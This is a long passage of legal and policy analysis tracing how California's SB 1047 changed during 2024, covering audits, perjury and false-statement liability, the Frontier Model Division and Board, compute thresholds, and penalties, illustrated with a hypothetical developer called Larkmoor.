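The bill gave outsiders a role from the start, but in February it was weak. Developers without a determination had to ensure that they carried out their protocols as written, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate", and they would presumably decide what was appropriate. The Division also had to set up a scheme to accredit third parties, for three years at a time, to certify that developers were following its standards. Developers did not have to hire an accredited third party or mention one in their filings. The April text made this explicit by calling the accreditation process optional.

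The June amendments made the outside check compulsory. From 2028, a developer would need an accredited auditor's certificate to use a covered model or make it available for commercial or public use. It would also have to attach a certificate to its yearly filing. The auditor had to certify that the developer met its legal duties, whereas under the earlier texts an accredited third party would have certified that it followed the Division's best practices and standards. The committee gave no specific reason for the change, but its analysis began with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies said that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

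The June text contained a second audit duty. The drafters had deleted "as appropriate" from the clause on carrying out the protocol, so developers had to conduct audits, including through third-party auditors, and the clause set no starting date. Larkmoor could have read the 2028 date as the start of outside auditing and been in breach from 2025.

A compulsory certificate would have given private auditors a veto over new models. If Larkmoor's auditor had refused to certify a model in February 2028, Larkmoor could not have released it, even if the failing was minor and unrelated to the model's dangers. Releases would also have depended on the Division accrediting enough auditors in time. If it had accredited none by January 2028, every new release would have had to wait.

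The California Legislature's text of 3 July removed the veto. Developers now had to hire a third-party auditor every year, still starting in 2028, to audit their compliance independently. The auditor's report had to assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It also had to identify any noncompliance and recommend improvements, and the lead auditor had to sign it. The developer attached the latest report to its yearly certification. A bad report did not itself prevent a release, but it gave the Division an independent account of the developer's failings. The same amendments abolished accreditation, which left the Division to issue guidance on good auditing practice, and deleted the undated audit duty.

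This was a better design than the June certificate in one respect. Auditors are under great pressure to pass a client if failing it would stop a product launch, whereas a written report lets them record a problem without shutting down the client's business. But the developer still chose and presumably paid the auditor, so some of that pressure would have remained.

In the version sent to the Governor, the audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, two years earlier than in the 3 July version. The only later amendments were those of 19 and 22 August, so one of these moved the date. Calvin's overview of the changes announced on 15 August covers new binding regulations for auditors and penalties for those who misrepresent their findings, but does not mention an earlier start. This is only weak evidence that the floor amendments of 22 August moved the date, since the overview mainly presented the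 changes as answers to critics, and Calvin had little reason to draw attention to one that made the bill stricter.

The enrolled text required auditors to follow regulations from the Government Operations Agency, but the summary at the head of the bill gave the agency until 1 January 2027 to issue them. Under the new date, an auditor working in 2026 might therefore have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, at a time when few people had ever audited the safety of a frontier model. The enrolled text also no longer required developers to attach the audit report to the officer's statement. Instead, they had to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General.

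### Larkmoor's filings over two years

Suppose Larkmoor begins training on 1 February 2026, finishes on 1 September, completes its tests on 30 September and releases the model on 15 October. In the versions of the bill that create the Division, suppose it sets 31 January as the date for yearly certifications. For the enrolled text, suppose the yearly statement falls due a year after the first one, which the bill did not specify. The table covers the two years from the start of training.

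| Date | February text, no determination | February text, determination after testing | 20 June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1 February 2026 | Full protocol to the Division | Full protocol to the Division | Full protocol to the Division | Redacted protocol published and sent to the Attorney General |
| By 14 November 2026 | None | Certification with test methods and results | Certification of compliance | Officer's statement to the Attorney General |
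| 31 January 2027 | Officer's yearly certification | None | Officer's yearly certification | None |
| By 14 November 2027 | None | None | None | Officer's yearly statement to the Attorney General |
| 31 January 2028 | Officer's yearly certification | None | Officer's yearly certification, with an accredited auditor's certificate | None |
| Outside audits | Third parties "as appropriate" | Third parties "as appropriate" until the determination | Third-party audits with no set dates; certificate required from 2028 | One audit in 2026 and one in 2027, with redacted reports published |

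Under the February version of the bill, if Larkmoor had been able to make its determination before training, it would have filed only one certification, in January 2026, and would not have needed a protocol.

The June text required the most certifications, with three in two years, two of them only 11 weeks apart. The enrolled text required two statements, as did the February text for a developer without a determination. Larkmoor would still have spent more under the enrolled text than under the February text, because it would also have had to pay for two audits and prepare a protocol and two audit reports for publication. An outsider could have read only the Division's summaries under the February text, but under the enrolled text could have compared Larkmoor's published promises with an auditor's account of whether it had kept them.

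The dates in the last column depend on Larkmoor using the model only for training and evaluation until its release. If its engineers had begun using the model for their ordinary work on 10 September, the first statement would have been due on 10 October, five days before any customer had access.

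## Perjury and what replaced it

Until August 2024, the bill required company officers to make its certifications "under penalty of perjury", so an officer who lied in one could have gone to jail. Some opponents claimed that developers could also go to jail for honest mistakes. The drafters removed the clause that month. To explain what would deter lying instead, Senator Wiener's office pointed to civil penalties, while one of the bill's sponsors pointed to existing law on false documents.

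### Which filings carried the clause

The California Legislature's February text attached the perjury clause to only one of its three certifications, the one a developer filed before training to claim that its model was safe. The certification after testing and the yearly certification lacked it. A company had a strong motive to lie before training, since the finding freed it from most of the bill's duties. But the certification after testing brought the same exemption, so the drafters do not seem to have followed a consistent principle. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the 20 March text mentioned perjury only for the finding before training, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still had the clause only there on 8 April.

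The California Legislature's text of 16 April extended the clause to the other two certifications, possibly to match the digest, the summary that the Legislative Counsel's office writes at the head of each California bill. Since February the digest had mentioned "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" directly after describing the yearly certification, although the bill's text on that certification did not yet mention perjury.

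The same sentence served an accounting purpose and did not mean that the bill created a new crime. California's constitution makes the state reimburse local governments for many of the costs it imposes on them, but not for the cost of enforcing a new or changed crime. Counties prosecute and jail people for perjury, so the February text ended with a section claiming this exception. The crime of perjury would have stayed the same, but people could have committed it in new documents.

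| Text (2024) | Filings under penalty of perjury | Filings without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 8 April | Certification before training | Certification after testing; yearly certification |
| 16 April to 5 June | All three certifications | None |
| 20 June and 3 July | Yearly certification; certification within 30 days of release | None |
| 19 August to enrolled bill | None | Yearly statement; statement within 30 days of first use or release |

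The table omits the safety and security protocol because no version of the bill attached the perjury clause to it. In reporting the critics' argument, however, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, an article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, treats it as fact that developers submitted their protocols under penalty of perjury. The California Legislature's text of 3 July required developers only to give the Frontier Model Division a copy. The law firm Orrick (2024) correctly placed the clause on the certificate of compliance in its July summary.

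The distinction matters because a protocol consists largely of plans and predictions, which can fail without anyone having lied. But the certification did cover the duty to have an adequate protocol, so an officer who certified compliance knowing that the protocol was a sham would have been lying under penalty of perjury.

### What perjury requires

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury, where state law permits this, commits perjury by wilfully stating as true a material matter that he or she knows to be false. Section 126 sets the sentence at two, three or four years. A false statement can be material if it might have had an effect, even if it had none, and section 123 rules out the defence that the signer did not realise it was material. Prosecutors cannot prove that the statement was false solely through one other person's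 contrary testimony.

Section 125 widens the offence by treating an "unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a statement that one knows to be false. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken, though the section read alone could cover any confident error. The section therefore applies mainly to people who assert something as fact while aware that they do not know whether it is true.

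The hardest case for this law is a forecast. Suppose that in January 2026 Larkmoor's chief scientist certifies that its planned model qualifies for the exemption, citing trial runs that predict it will score lower than the larger competitor's model on every relevant benchmark. In September the finished model beats the competitor's at writing software. She has not committed perjury, because she reported the trial runs accurately and believed the prediction. She would have committed perjury if she had expected Larkmoor's model to beat the competitor's and certified the opposite.

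Her wording would also have mattered. If she had written that the model "will have no hazardous capability", a prosecutor could have cited section 125, because this would have been an unqualified statement about something nobody could know before training. But the bill required the certification to specify the basis for the determination, so she could have set out her evidence and its limits instead. The clause excusing good-faith errors applied to the company's compliance with the bill and would have made no difference to a perjury charge.

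Now suppose Larkmoor has no exemption and must certify its compliance every year. A faulty script drops three failed tests from the safety team's report, and the chief technology officer reads the report, believes it and signs. He is not guilty of perjury because he made an honest mistake, but Larkmoor may still have breached the bill if its testing was inadequate.

The same officer is at greater risk if he signs without reading anything. He may hope that Larkmoor has complied, but he knows he has not checked, so an unqualified certification would closely fit section 125. The June amendments reduced this risk for the yearly certification by requiring him to describe what he had reviewed. A certification that discloses a one-page memo as its only basis is a qualified statement. The certification due within 30 days of release required no such description, so an officer who certified compliance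 without explaining his basis would have had less protection.

In the last case, the officer lies. The safety team shows him that the altered model completed a simulated attack on a power grid, and he certifies that no test revealed a dangerous ability. This is perjury if a prosecutor can prove it. One engineer's account of the meeting would not be enough by itself, but the test log or an email to the officer might be.

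### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that opposed the bill throughout, promoted the claim that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to" foresee how others would misuse their software. Brookings, which quotes this, also reports a more extreme claim that the bill gave the Frontier Model Division "police powers" and let it lock people up merely for researching AI.

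The second claim was wrong about both the Division and the offence. The Division could review certifications, issue guidance, charge fees and advise the Attorney General on violations, but it could not arrest or prosecute anyone. A public prosecutor would have had to prove perjury to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Training a model without the required precautions exposed a company to a civil action, and no version of the bill made research a crime.

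Y Combinator's claim had slightly more basis. Until 20 June, a developer claiming the exemption had to consider what others might do to its model after training, so whoever certified the finding was vouching for a judgement about misuse. But perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, which is different from failing to think of a misuse. A developer that overlooked a foreseeable risk would have lost its exemption.

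The word "developers" also made the threat sound broader than it was. In the bill, a developer is usually a company, and only a chief technology officer or someone more senior could sign the yearly certification. The bill named no signatory for some other filings, and ordinary programmers were at risk only if their employer asked them to sign one of those. From 5 June the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so few start-up founders would have had anything to certify.

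Wiener rejected the claim about jail in an open letter in July, arguing that perjury requires a deliberate lie. His office repeated in August that opponents had misrepresented the provision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had complained in June of "misconception" about the bill, but the corrections that opened its analysis concerned costs, licensing and shutdown requirements rather than perjury.

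Wiener was right about honest mistakes, but his answer did not cover section 125. An officer who certified the company's compliance without knowing whether it had complied could have been at risk, even if he did not know of any violation. This is still far from being jailed for failing to predict a misuse, and a careful officer could have avoided the risk by reading the evidence and stating what he had not verified.

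Supporters could also argue that the clause was ordinary. Californians sign state tax returns and driving licence applications under penalty of perjury, and few see this as putting them at serious risk of prosecution. The comparison is only partly fair, because those forms mostly ask people for facts about themselves, such as their income or address. Larkmoor's officer would have had to vouch for the work of many employees, measured against duties to take "reasonable" precautions that no court had yet interpreted. If a court later disagreed with him about what was reasonable, that would not mean he had lied, but he might have worried about it when he signed.

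The clause's threat of jail would probably have led to fewer lies but also to less definite answers, which could have made the filings less useful. Section 125 applies only to unqualified statements, so a lawyer would have advised the officer to qualify everything. The Division wanted to know how likely the protocol was to fail, and it might have received several pages of caveats instead.

### Lying to the state after August

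On 15 August Wiener's office announced that the amendments would "replace criminal penalties for perjury with civil penalties". It said a civil penalty "serves well as a deterrent against lying to the government". The amended bill included civil penalties, but none specifically for a developer's false statement of compliance.

The main penalty in SB 1047's enrolled text applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If Larkmoor's officer lied to the Attorney General by saying the model had failed to complete the simulated grid attack, the lie alone would injure nobody. If a criminal later used the model to cause a blackout, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, but it would be easier to base the case on Larkmoor's release of a dangerous model than on the lie. To show that the lie caused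 the blackout, the state would have to argue that it would have intervened in time if it had known the truth.

Under the stricter July text, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from 2026 for any failure to meet a developer's duties, without showing harm. A court might well have counted a false certification as such a failure. Larkmoor spent $150 million on computing, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of that, or $15 million. So in August the drafters removed both the perjury clause and the civil penalty that might have applied to a lie before it did any harm. For developers' filings, the office's description was nearly the opposite of what happened.

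It was more accurate for auditors. The enrolled text prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report and set a penalty for them that did not depend on harm. An auditor who knowingly repeated Larkmoor's false account of its tests could have been penalized, while Larkmoor would have faced no equivalent penalty for the original lie.

Even this provision had drafting errors. The penalty clause singled out violations of paragraph (6) of the audit rules, but paragraph (6) covered the developer's duty to publish the report, and the ban on misrepresentation was in paragraph (7). An auditor who lied would probably still have been liable, because the clause also covered intentional violations of the other paragraphs. The size of the penalty was less clear. The $50,000 limit for a first violation referred only to the rules for computing clusters, so an auditor's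 first offence had no obvious limit of its own below the $10 million limit for related violations.

The enrolled text did prohibit developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their safety and security protocols "in a manner that violates" existing state law on competition or any other state law. This added little, because it covered only statements that were already illegal. It also did not replace the perjury clause, because the 3 July text contained the same prohibition. The existing law on competition includes California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful or fraudulent business practices and allows the Attorney General to seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court treated each of Larkmoor's two false statements in two years as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000.

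A court could also have ordered Larkmoor to correct its false statement to the Attorney General. In a later lawsuit, the state might have used the statement as evidence of fraud to seek punitive damages, which the bill allowed under a section of the Civil Code that requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud. But the state would first have had to discover the lie and have grounds to claim damages.

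The sponsors relied on a different deterrent. Calvin wrote that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability" and that the statements "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". He did not name the law, but it was most likely section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged instrument for filing, registration or recording in a public office. The usual sentence is 16 months, two years or three years. If this section applied, an officer who lied to the Attorney General could still have gone to prison, for up to three years instead of four.

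Nothing in the enrolled text would have prevented such a prosecution. The bill preserved duties under other laws, and its enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws". It also did not create a special offence, which can displace a general one under California law. In *People v. Murphy* (2011), for example, the state Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use section 115 against a woman who had filed a false report of vehicle theft, because the Vehicle Code had its own, lesser offence for that conduct.

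The main doubt is whether the statement counts as an "instrument". Older decisions used the word for documents that create or transfer legal rights, such as deeds and contracts. Later courts have read it more broadly, and a company's signed statement to the Attorney General, required by statute, could reasonably count as one. A defence lawyer could reply that the statement gave Larkmoor no right or permission, and that the bill told developers to "submit" it without providing for anyone to file or record it. The broader reading seems more likely to succeed, but the bill could have settled the question in one sentence.

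Calvin's two claims are compatible only if "no new criminal liability" means no new crime. If section 115 covered the statements, the bill would have created another document in which people could commit an existing felony. The perjury clause had done much the same, and an earlier digest had described that as expanding the crime. The digest of the enrolled bill no longer mentioned perjury or any effect on criminal law.

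For an officer who knowingly lied, the change may therefore have been small. Prosecutors would even have had one advantage under section 115, because the rule against proving falsity with a single witness applies only to perjury. The officer who signed without checking would have benefited most. Section 115 requires knowledge that the document is false, and section 125, which treats some ignorance as knowledge of falsity, is part of the law of perjury. The enrolled text still required such an officer to describe how he had verified compliance, but he faced less legal risk than under the July text if he certified it without reading the file.

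## The Frontier Model Division and where its functions went

Even if the threat of prison kept officers' statements honest, someone in state government had to read them and recognise any danger they disclosed. Until August 2024, the bill gave that job to a new office, the Frontier Model Division. The drafters then removed the Division from the bill. They split some of its work between the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency, a cabinet-level body that handles much of the state's internal administration, and dropped the rest.

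### The office in the February text

The February text of SB 1047 put the Division inside the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. The Division would have had to review developers' annual certifications and publish summaries of its findings. It would also have had to advise the Attorney General on possible violations, publish anonymised reports of safety incidents, and accredit outside assessors. It would have run confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law.

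Some of the Frontier Model Division's tasks had little to do with individual companies. The bill required it to describe the kinds of AI events that might justify a state of emergency and the orders the Governor could then give, and to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on both. Another committee would have written evaluation guidelines for developers of harmless open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, and looked into tax credits for open-source developers whose models the bill did not cover. The Division also had to monitor the market for AI models and help the Legislature with AI bills on request.

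The Division's strongest power was to issue guidance that some developers had to follow. Before training, a developer without a safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance", which included any applicable guidance from the Division. The developer's safety and security protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set in its guidance. If the Division had advised developers to store model weights only on machines with no internet connection, Larkmoor would have had to do so before it could start training. California's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish binding rules in draft and take comments on them, whatever the agency calls the rules, so a court might have required the Division to follow that procedure. The February text did not address whether the procedure applied to the Division's guidance.

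The Division could not license models, and developers did not have to wait for a reply after sending in their filings. It also could not sue or fine anyone, because only the Attorney General could go to court. The Attorney General would still have found the Division's advice hard to ignore, since the February text required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. The Division could also demand records from the operators of large computing clusters, who had to document their checks on customers and keep the documents for seven years. Those records might have revealed a developer that rented a cluster, trained a covered model and filed nothing.

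### June: a board above the Division

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required amendments that expanded the Division's role. It would accredit the auditors that every developer now had to use and, from 2027, set the number of operations that made a model a covered model. The committee recognised that the Division could then decide both who was subject to the bill and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore placed a five-member Board of Frontier Models over the Division from January 2026 to provide transparency, accountability and public participation.

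The Governor would appoint three of the five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The committee hoped this mixture would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

It also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, without giving a separate reason. The Department is part of the Agency, so the Division moved up one level within the same branch of the administration.

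While the Division gained these powers over who was covered, it lost its power to bind developers through guidance. Under the June text, developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, along with that of the federal standards institute NIST and other reputable bodies. The committee did not mention this change when it explained its amendments.

The bill did not require licenses for models, but its June text would have had the Division license the auditors whose certificates developers would have needed from 2028. The committee nevertheless insisted that the bill created no licensing regime.

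### The power over thresholds

The committee wanted a threshold that could move in either direction. If models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless, testing all of them could overwhelm the Division. But better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. The committee noted that the European Union already used 10^25 as a comparable threshold.

It described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained", mainly because the Division could not change the $100 million cost test. This was right for newly trained models, whose coverage the Division could in practice have reduced but hardly expanded. At Larkmoor's rate of 75 cents per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the operations threshold below 10^26 would have brought in no model trained at that price. It could have brought one in only if cloud computing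 cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations.

The June text had no cost test for fine-tuning, however, and the committee doubted that the starting threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was low enough. A leaked and possibly unreliable figure put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The committee compared this with OpenAI's advice that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million. If the Division had acted on this comparison, it might have set the threshold so low that many of Larkmoor's ordinary customers became developers, each having to write its own protocol and hire an auditor. In August the drafters prevented this by adding a $10 million cost test, which Calvin pointed out no agency could change. At Larkmoor's rate, $10 million pays for about 1.3 × 10^25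 operations.

Critics had objected before June to the Division's influence over which models the bill covered. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a commentary from late spring, complained that the Division could expand its own jurisdiction, citing its duty to issue guidance by 1 July 2026. The complaint went too far, because guidance could not change the statute. But the bill then still covered models of similar performance, so guidance on which benchmarks counted would have settled many doubtful cases. The cost threshold of 5 June removed that problem. Two weeks later, the Division received an open-ended power to change the threshold by regulation.

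### What the office would have cost

Fees from developers, including one for each certification, were meant to pay for the Division. It could charge no more than its reasonable operating costs. The fees would go into a special fund, and the Division could spend them only after the Legislature appropriated the money.

No company would have owed a fee until somebody trained a covered model, so the state would probably have had to pay the first staff from other revenue. Few companies would have shared the cost. If the Division had cost $10 million a year and five developers had split this equally, each would have paid $2 million a year, about 1.3 per cent of what Larkmoor spent on computing.

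BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists two analyses by the Senate Appropriations Committee, dated 3 May and 16 May, and one by the Assembly Appropriations Committee, dated 5 August. These committees examine what bills would cost the state. Each placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills to decide on them together. Hyperdimensional reports that the Senate committee counted "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's leading expenses. Those costs presumably came from the perjury clause, and they would not have depended on how many people the Division employed.

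Cost estimates for two later proposals give a rough sense of scale. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure's new commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. For SB 53, a 2025 bill that created no such commission, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis put the Department of Justice's costs in the low millions a year. The commission may have had a wider remit than the Division, so the gap between the estimates is at most a loose guide to what California would have saved in 2024.

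### August: the Division goes and the Board grows

The August amendments abolished the Division. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' concerns about "excessive institutional overhead". He wrote that the Government Operations Agency would take over the Division's three most important responsibilities, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. His list did not include reviewing developers' certifications.

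MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, a newsletter article from that month, called the loss of a new agency the biggest amendment and said the Board would still issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, however, the Agency would write the regulations and guidance, and the Board would have to approve them before they took effect. The Board had no stated power to write its own. If the Board had rejected the Agency's first threshold, the figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force.

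The Board grew from five members to nine. Three of the new seats went to experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure; and AI safety. These fields correspond fairly closely to the first three critical harms listed in the bill. The Governor would appoint the three experts and the members from industry and the open-source community. The Speaker would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members for whom the text specified no expertise. The Governor would still appoint a majority, five of nine members instead of three of five.

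Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in an entity that the Board regulated. These rules fitted awkwardly with two others. One reserved a seat for the AI industry, and its holder would have had to come from a company the bill did not cover, or have left a covered company and sold any shares in it. Under the other, every member served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, so a Governor could dismiss a member despite being barred from instructing one.

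The Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance, which had to be consistent with that of NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A bill signed in September 2024 would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2025, so developers might have been subject to its duties for two years before the Agency issued any guidance on them. Developers only had to consider the guidance, as in the June version, but the Agency's rules for auditors would have been binding.

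The table lists the functions that the Division had at some point between February and July, and what became of each.

| Function of the Division | Fate in the enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Receive and review yearly certifications | Attorney General receives them as statements; no duty to review |
| Publish summaries of its findings | Dropped |
| Receive full safety and security protocols | Developer publishes a redacted copy; Attorney General may ask for the full one |
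| Receive reports of safety incidents | Attorney General |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Dropped |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Dropped |
| Obtain records from computing clusters | Attorney General |
| Issue guidance on developers' duties | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Update the computing thresholds (from June) | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
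| Accredit outside assessors | Dropped in July; Government Operations Agency regulates audits, with the Board's approval |
| Propose jury instructions | Dropped; the factors move into the bill |
| Advise on AI emergencies | Dropped |
| Run an open-source advisory committee | Dropped; one Board seat for the open-source community |
| Host confidential meetings of developers | Dropped by 5 June |
| Assist the Legislature and monitor the market | Dropped by 5 June |
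| Charge fees | Dropped |

### From jury instructions to the test of reasonable care

One of the Division's minor tasks in the February version of the bill had lasting effects. The Division had to propose model jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts and approves their standard instructions. The instructions were for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, and the Division had to consider five factors in drafting them.

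Calvin presented the enrolled bill's considerations for judging reasonable care as an August amendment. The August amendments did give them that role, but most of their wording came from the old list.

| Consideration in the enrolled bill | Source in the February list |
|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Rigour and detail of the protocol; extent and quality of its safeguards, testing and other precautions |
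| How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it | Whether the developer and its agents complied with it, and whether compliance might have avoided the harm |
| Whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models | The same comparison, limited to rigour and detail |
| Quality and rigour of the developer's investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of risks | Whether the developer carefully and rigorously investigated, documented and measured the risks |

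Under the February text, the listed factors would have reached a jury only if the Division had turned them into instructions and the Judicial Council had approved those instructions. By June, the bill expressly allowed the Council to decline. The enrolled text applied the factors directly in any court, making them "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had exercised the care that the bill required.

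The February instructions were for personal injury suits, so it made sense to ask whether following the protocol might have prevented the plaintiff's harm. By June the instructions were for suits over violations of the developers' duties. The enrolled considerations dropped the question about harm, so a court could use them to assess a developer's conduct before anyone had been hurt.

The comparison between developers also became more realistic. In the February wording, this factor compared only the written protocols, while the enrolled text compared them "in quality and implementation". Suppose Larkmoor's protocol contains 20 tests and Larkmoor runs them all, while a larger competitor's contains 40 but the competitor runs only 15. Larkmoor's protocol is probably inferior under the February wording, although another factor would have counted against the competitor for ignoring its own plan.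 Under the enrolled text, Larkmoor might well compare favorably.

If all frontier developers test badly, comparing their protocols can also protect all of them, because each protocol is comparable to the others. The words "not conclusive" would have let a court find the whole industry careless anyway, as it can in an ordinary negligence case, but the court would have needed expert evidence. The Division would have held every developer's full protocol and could have advised the Attorney General on how they differed. After August, a court would have depended on redacted copies, whatever the parties obtained through litigation, and the experts they hired.

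### The case against the office and the case for a reader

Calvin cited the objection about cost, which had some force for an office that would have supervised perhaps half a dozen companies. The office's discretion was a more serious objection. Hyperdimensional argued that leading practitioners still disputed the science of good practice in AI safety. An office that could turn its view of good practice into a legal requirement might have made a mistaken method mandatory. This is a strong objection to the February text, which required developers to implement the guidance, but a much weaker one to the June text, which only required them to consider it. The enrolled bill left the Agency with a similar power to issue guidance anyway.

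The Division also risked capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It would have depended on a few developers for its fees, most of its information and probably some of its recruits. The Board's conflict rules addressed part of this risk, but only for Board members. Abolishing the Division removed the dependence on fees, but the Agency would have depended on developers just as much for technical knowledge and would have had fewer filings to learn from.

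This last difficulty affected the thresholds directly. When it set them, the Agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. The best evidence of that would have been in the officers' statements, but developers sent those to the Attorney General, whom the bill did not require to pass them on. In the June text, one office both received the certifications and set the threshold.

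The stronger argument for the Division is that the enrolled bill made developers submit statements but did not require anyone to read them. Suppose Larkmoor reports that its altered model completed three of ten stages in a simulated attack on a power grid, and the competitor, after better prompting, reports nine of ten for a similar model. Someone who understood both reports would suspect that Larkmoor had tested its model poorly, but a lawyer with no technical help might conclude that Larkmoor's model was safer.

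Under the enrolled bill, yearly auditors and the public could also have checked companies' compliance. They would probably have caught a company that ignored its own protocol more reliably than a small state office could. But an auditor would normally have seen one client's records at a time, and the public would have seen redacted documents without the officers' statements. Only the Attorney General would have received every statement, as the Division would have received every certification under earlier versions of the bill.

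The Attorney General could have hired specialists to read developers' statements of compliance. The bill provided no fees to pay for this, although it did send civil penalties to a fund for the Attorney General's enforcement work. The main penalty required harm or an imminent threat, so most of that money would have come too late to fund a review that might have prevented either.

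## Penalties and court orders before any harm

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty from a developer whose violation had hurt nobody. But the Attorney General could have asked a court to change, stop or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent danger. The enrolled bill required harm or imminent danger for the main penalty on developers and put no such condition on court orders.

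### The remedies from February to August

Under the California Legislature's February text, the Attorney General had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. A court could then impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. It could also grant "preventive relief", which meant injunctions (orders to do something or to stop doing it) and similar orders, such as one to delete the model and its weights. A court could grant preventive relief only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", but it could impose the penalty without either.

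Read literally, the bill set no condition on full shutdown orders either. It listed shutdown orders and damages in a separate paragraph, and the condition covered only the paragraph on preventive relief. On this reading, a court could have ordered the shutdown of a harmless model but could not have ordered its developer to repair it. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described shutdown orders and damages as subject to the same condition as injunctions.

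Business groups objected to both kinds of remedy. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, called the penalties "excessively harsh", citing the 10 percent figure and the deletion of models, though it acknowledged that deletion required an imminent risk or threat. In June, Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure enforcement. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

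The 3 July text let the Attorney General decide whether to sue. It also let the Labor Commissioner sue, according to the official summary reproduced on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page. It based the penalty on the cost of computing alone. Foley & Lardner, summarising the bill after the July vote, listed orders to modify, shut down or delete a model among the remedies. As before, such orders required harm or imminent risk, but penalties did not.

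The table compares the four versions. The June column follows the privacy committee's summary.

| | 7 February | 20 June | 3 July | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Attorney General must | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner may | Attorney General may |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | Same | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, from 2026 | Same as July |
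| Penalty without harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for an imminent risk or threat |
| Injunction without harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat | Same | Same | Yes |
| Deletion of a model | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Full shutdown | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

The change from "shall" to "may" mattered most for small breaches. Under the February wording, the Attorney General would have had to go to court even if a developer reported a safety incident after 73 hours instead of 72. From July, the bill would have let the Attorney General ignore such a lapse, but also a serious one. The change probably made little difference for serious breaches, since courts rarely force a public lawyer to bring a case even where a statute uses the word "shall".

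The new basis for penalties was easier to calculate and usually lower. Development cost could include data, failed experiments and equipment, and the parties could have argued over each item. The July and enrolled texts counted only the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. A developer that owned its chips would therefore have faced the same limit as one that rented them.

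The enrolled text still left the limit unclear for a fine-tuned model. The maximum first penalty for Larkmoor's customer, which became a developer by spending $30 million on fine-tuning, might have been $3 million. If the computing "used to train" its model included Larkmoor's original $150 million, the maximum was $18 million.

The California Legislature's enrolled text no longer listed shutdown or deletion as remedies, only "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court thought appropriate. A court could still have ordered either one under this wording. But judges normally make an injunction no broader than the problem requires, and without a mention of deletion in the statute, the Attorney General would have found it harder to explain why locking the weights away was not enough.

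### A skipped protocol, without and with harm

Suppose Larkmoor trains its model in 2026 without writing a safety and security protocol, then releases it in October, and nobody comes to harm. Besides the $150 million of computing, it has spent $50 million on data, storage and other non-labour items.

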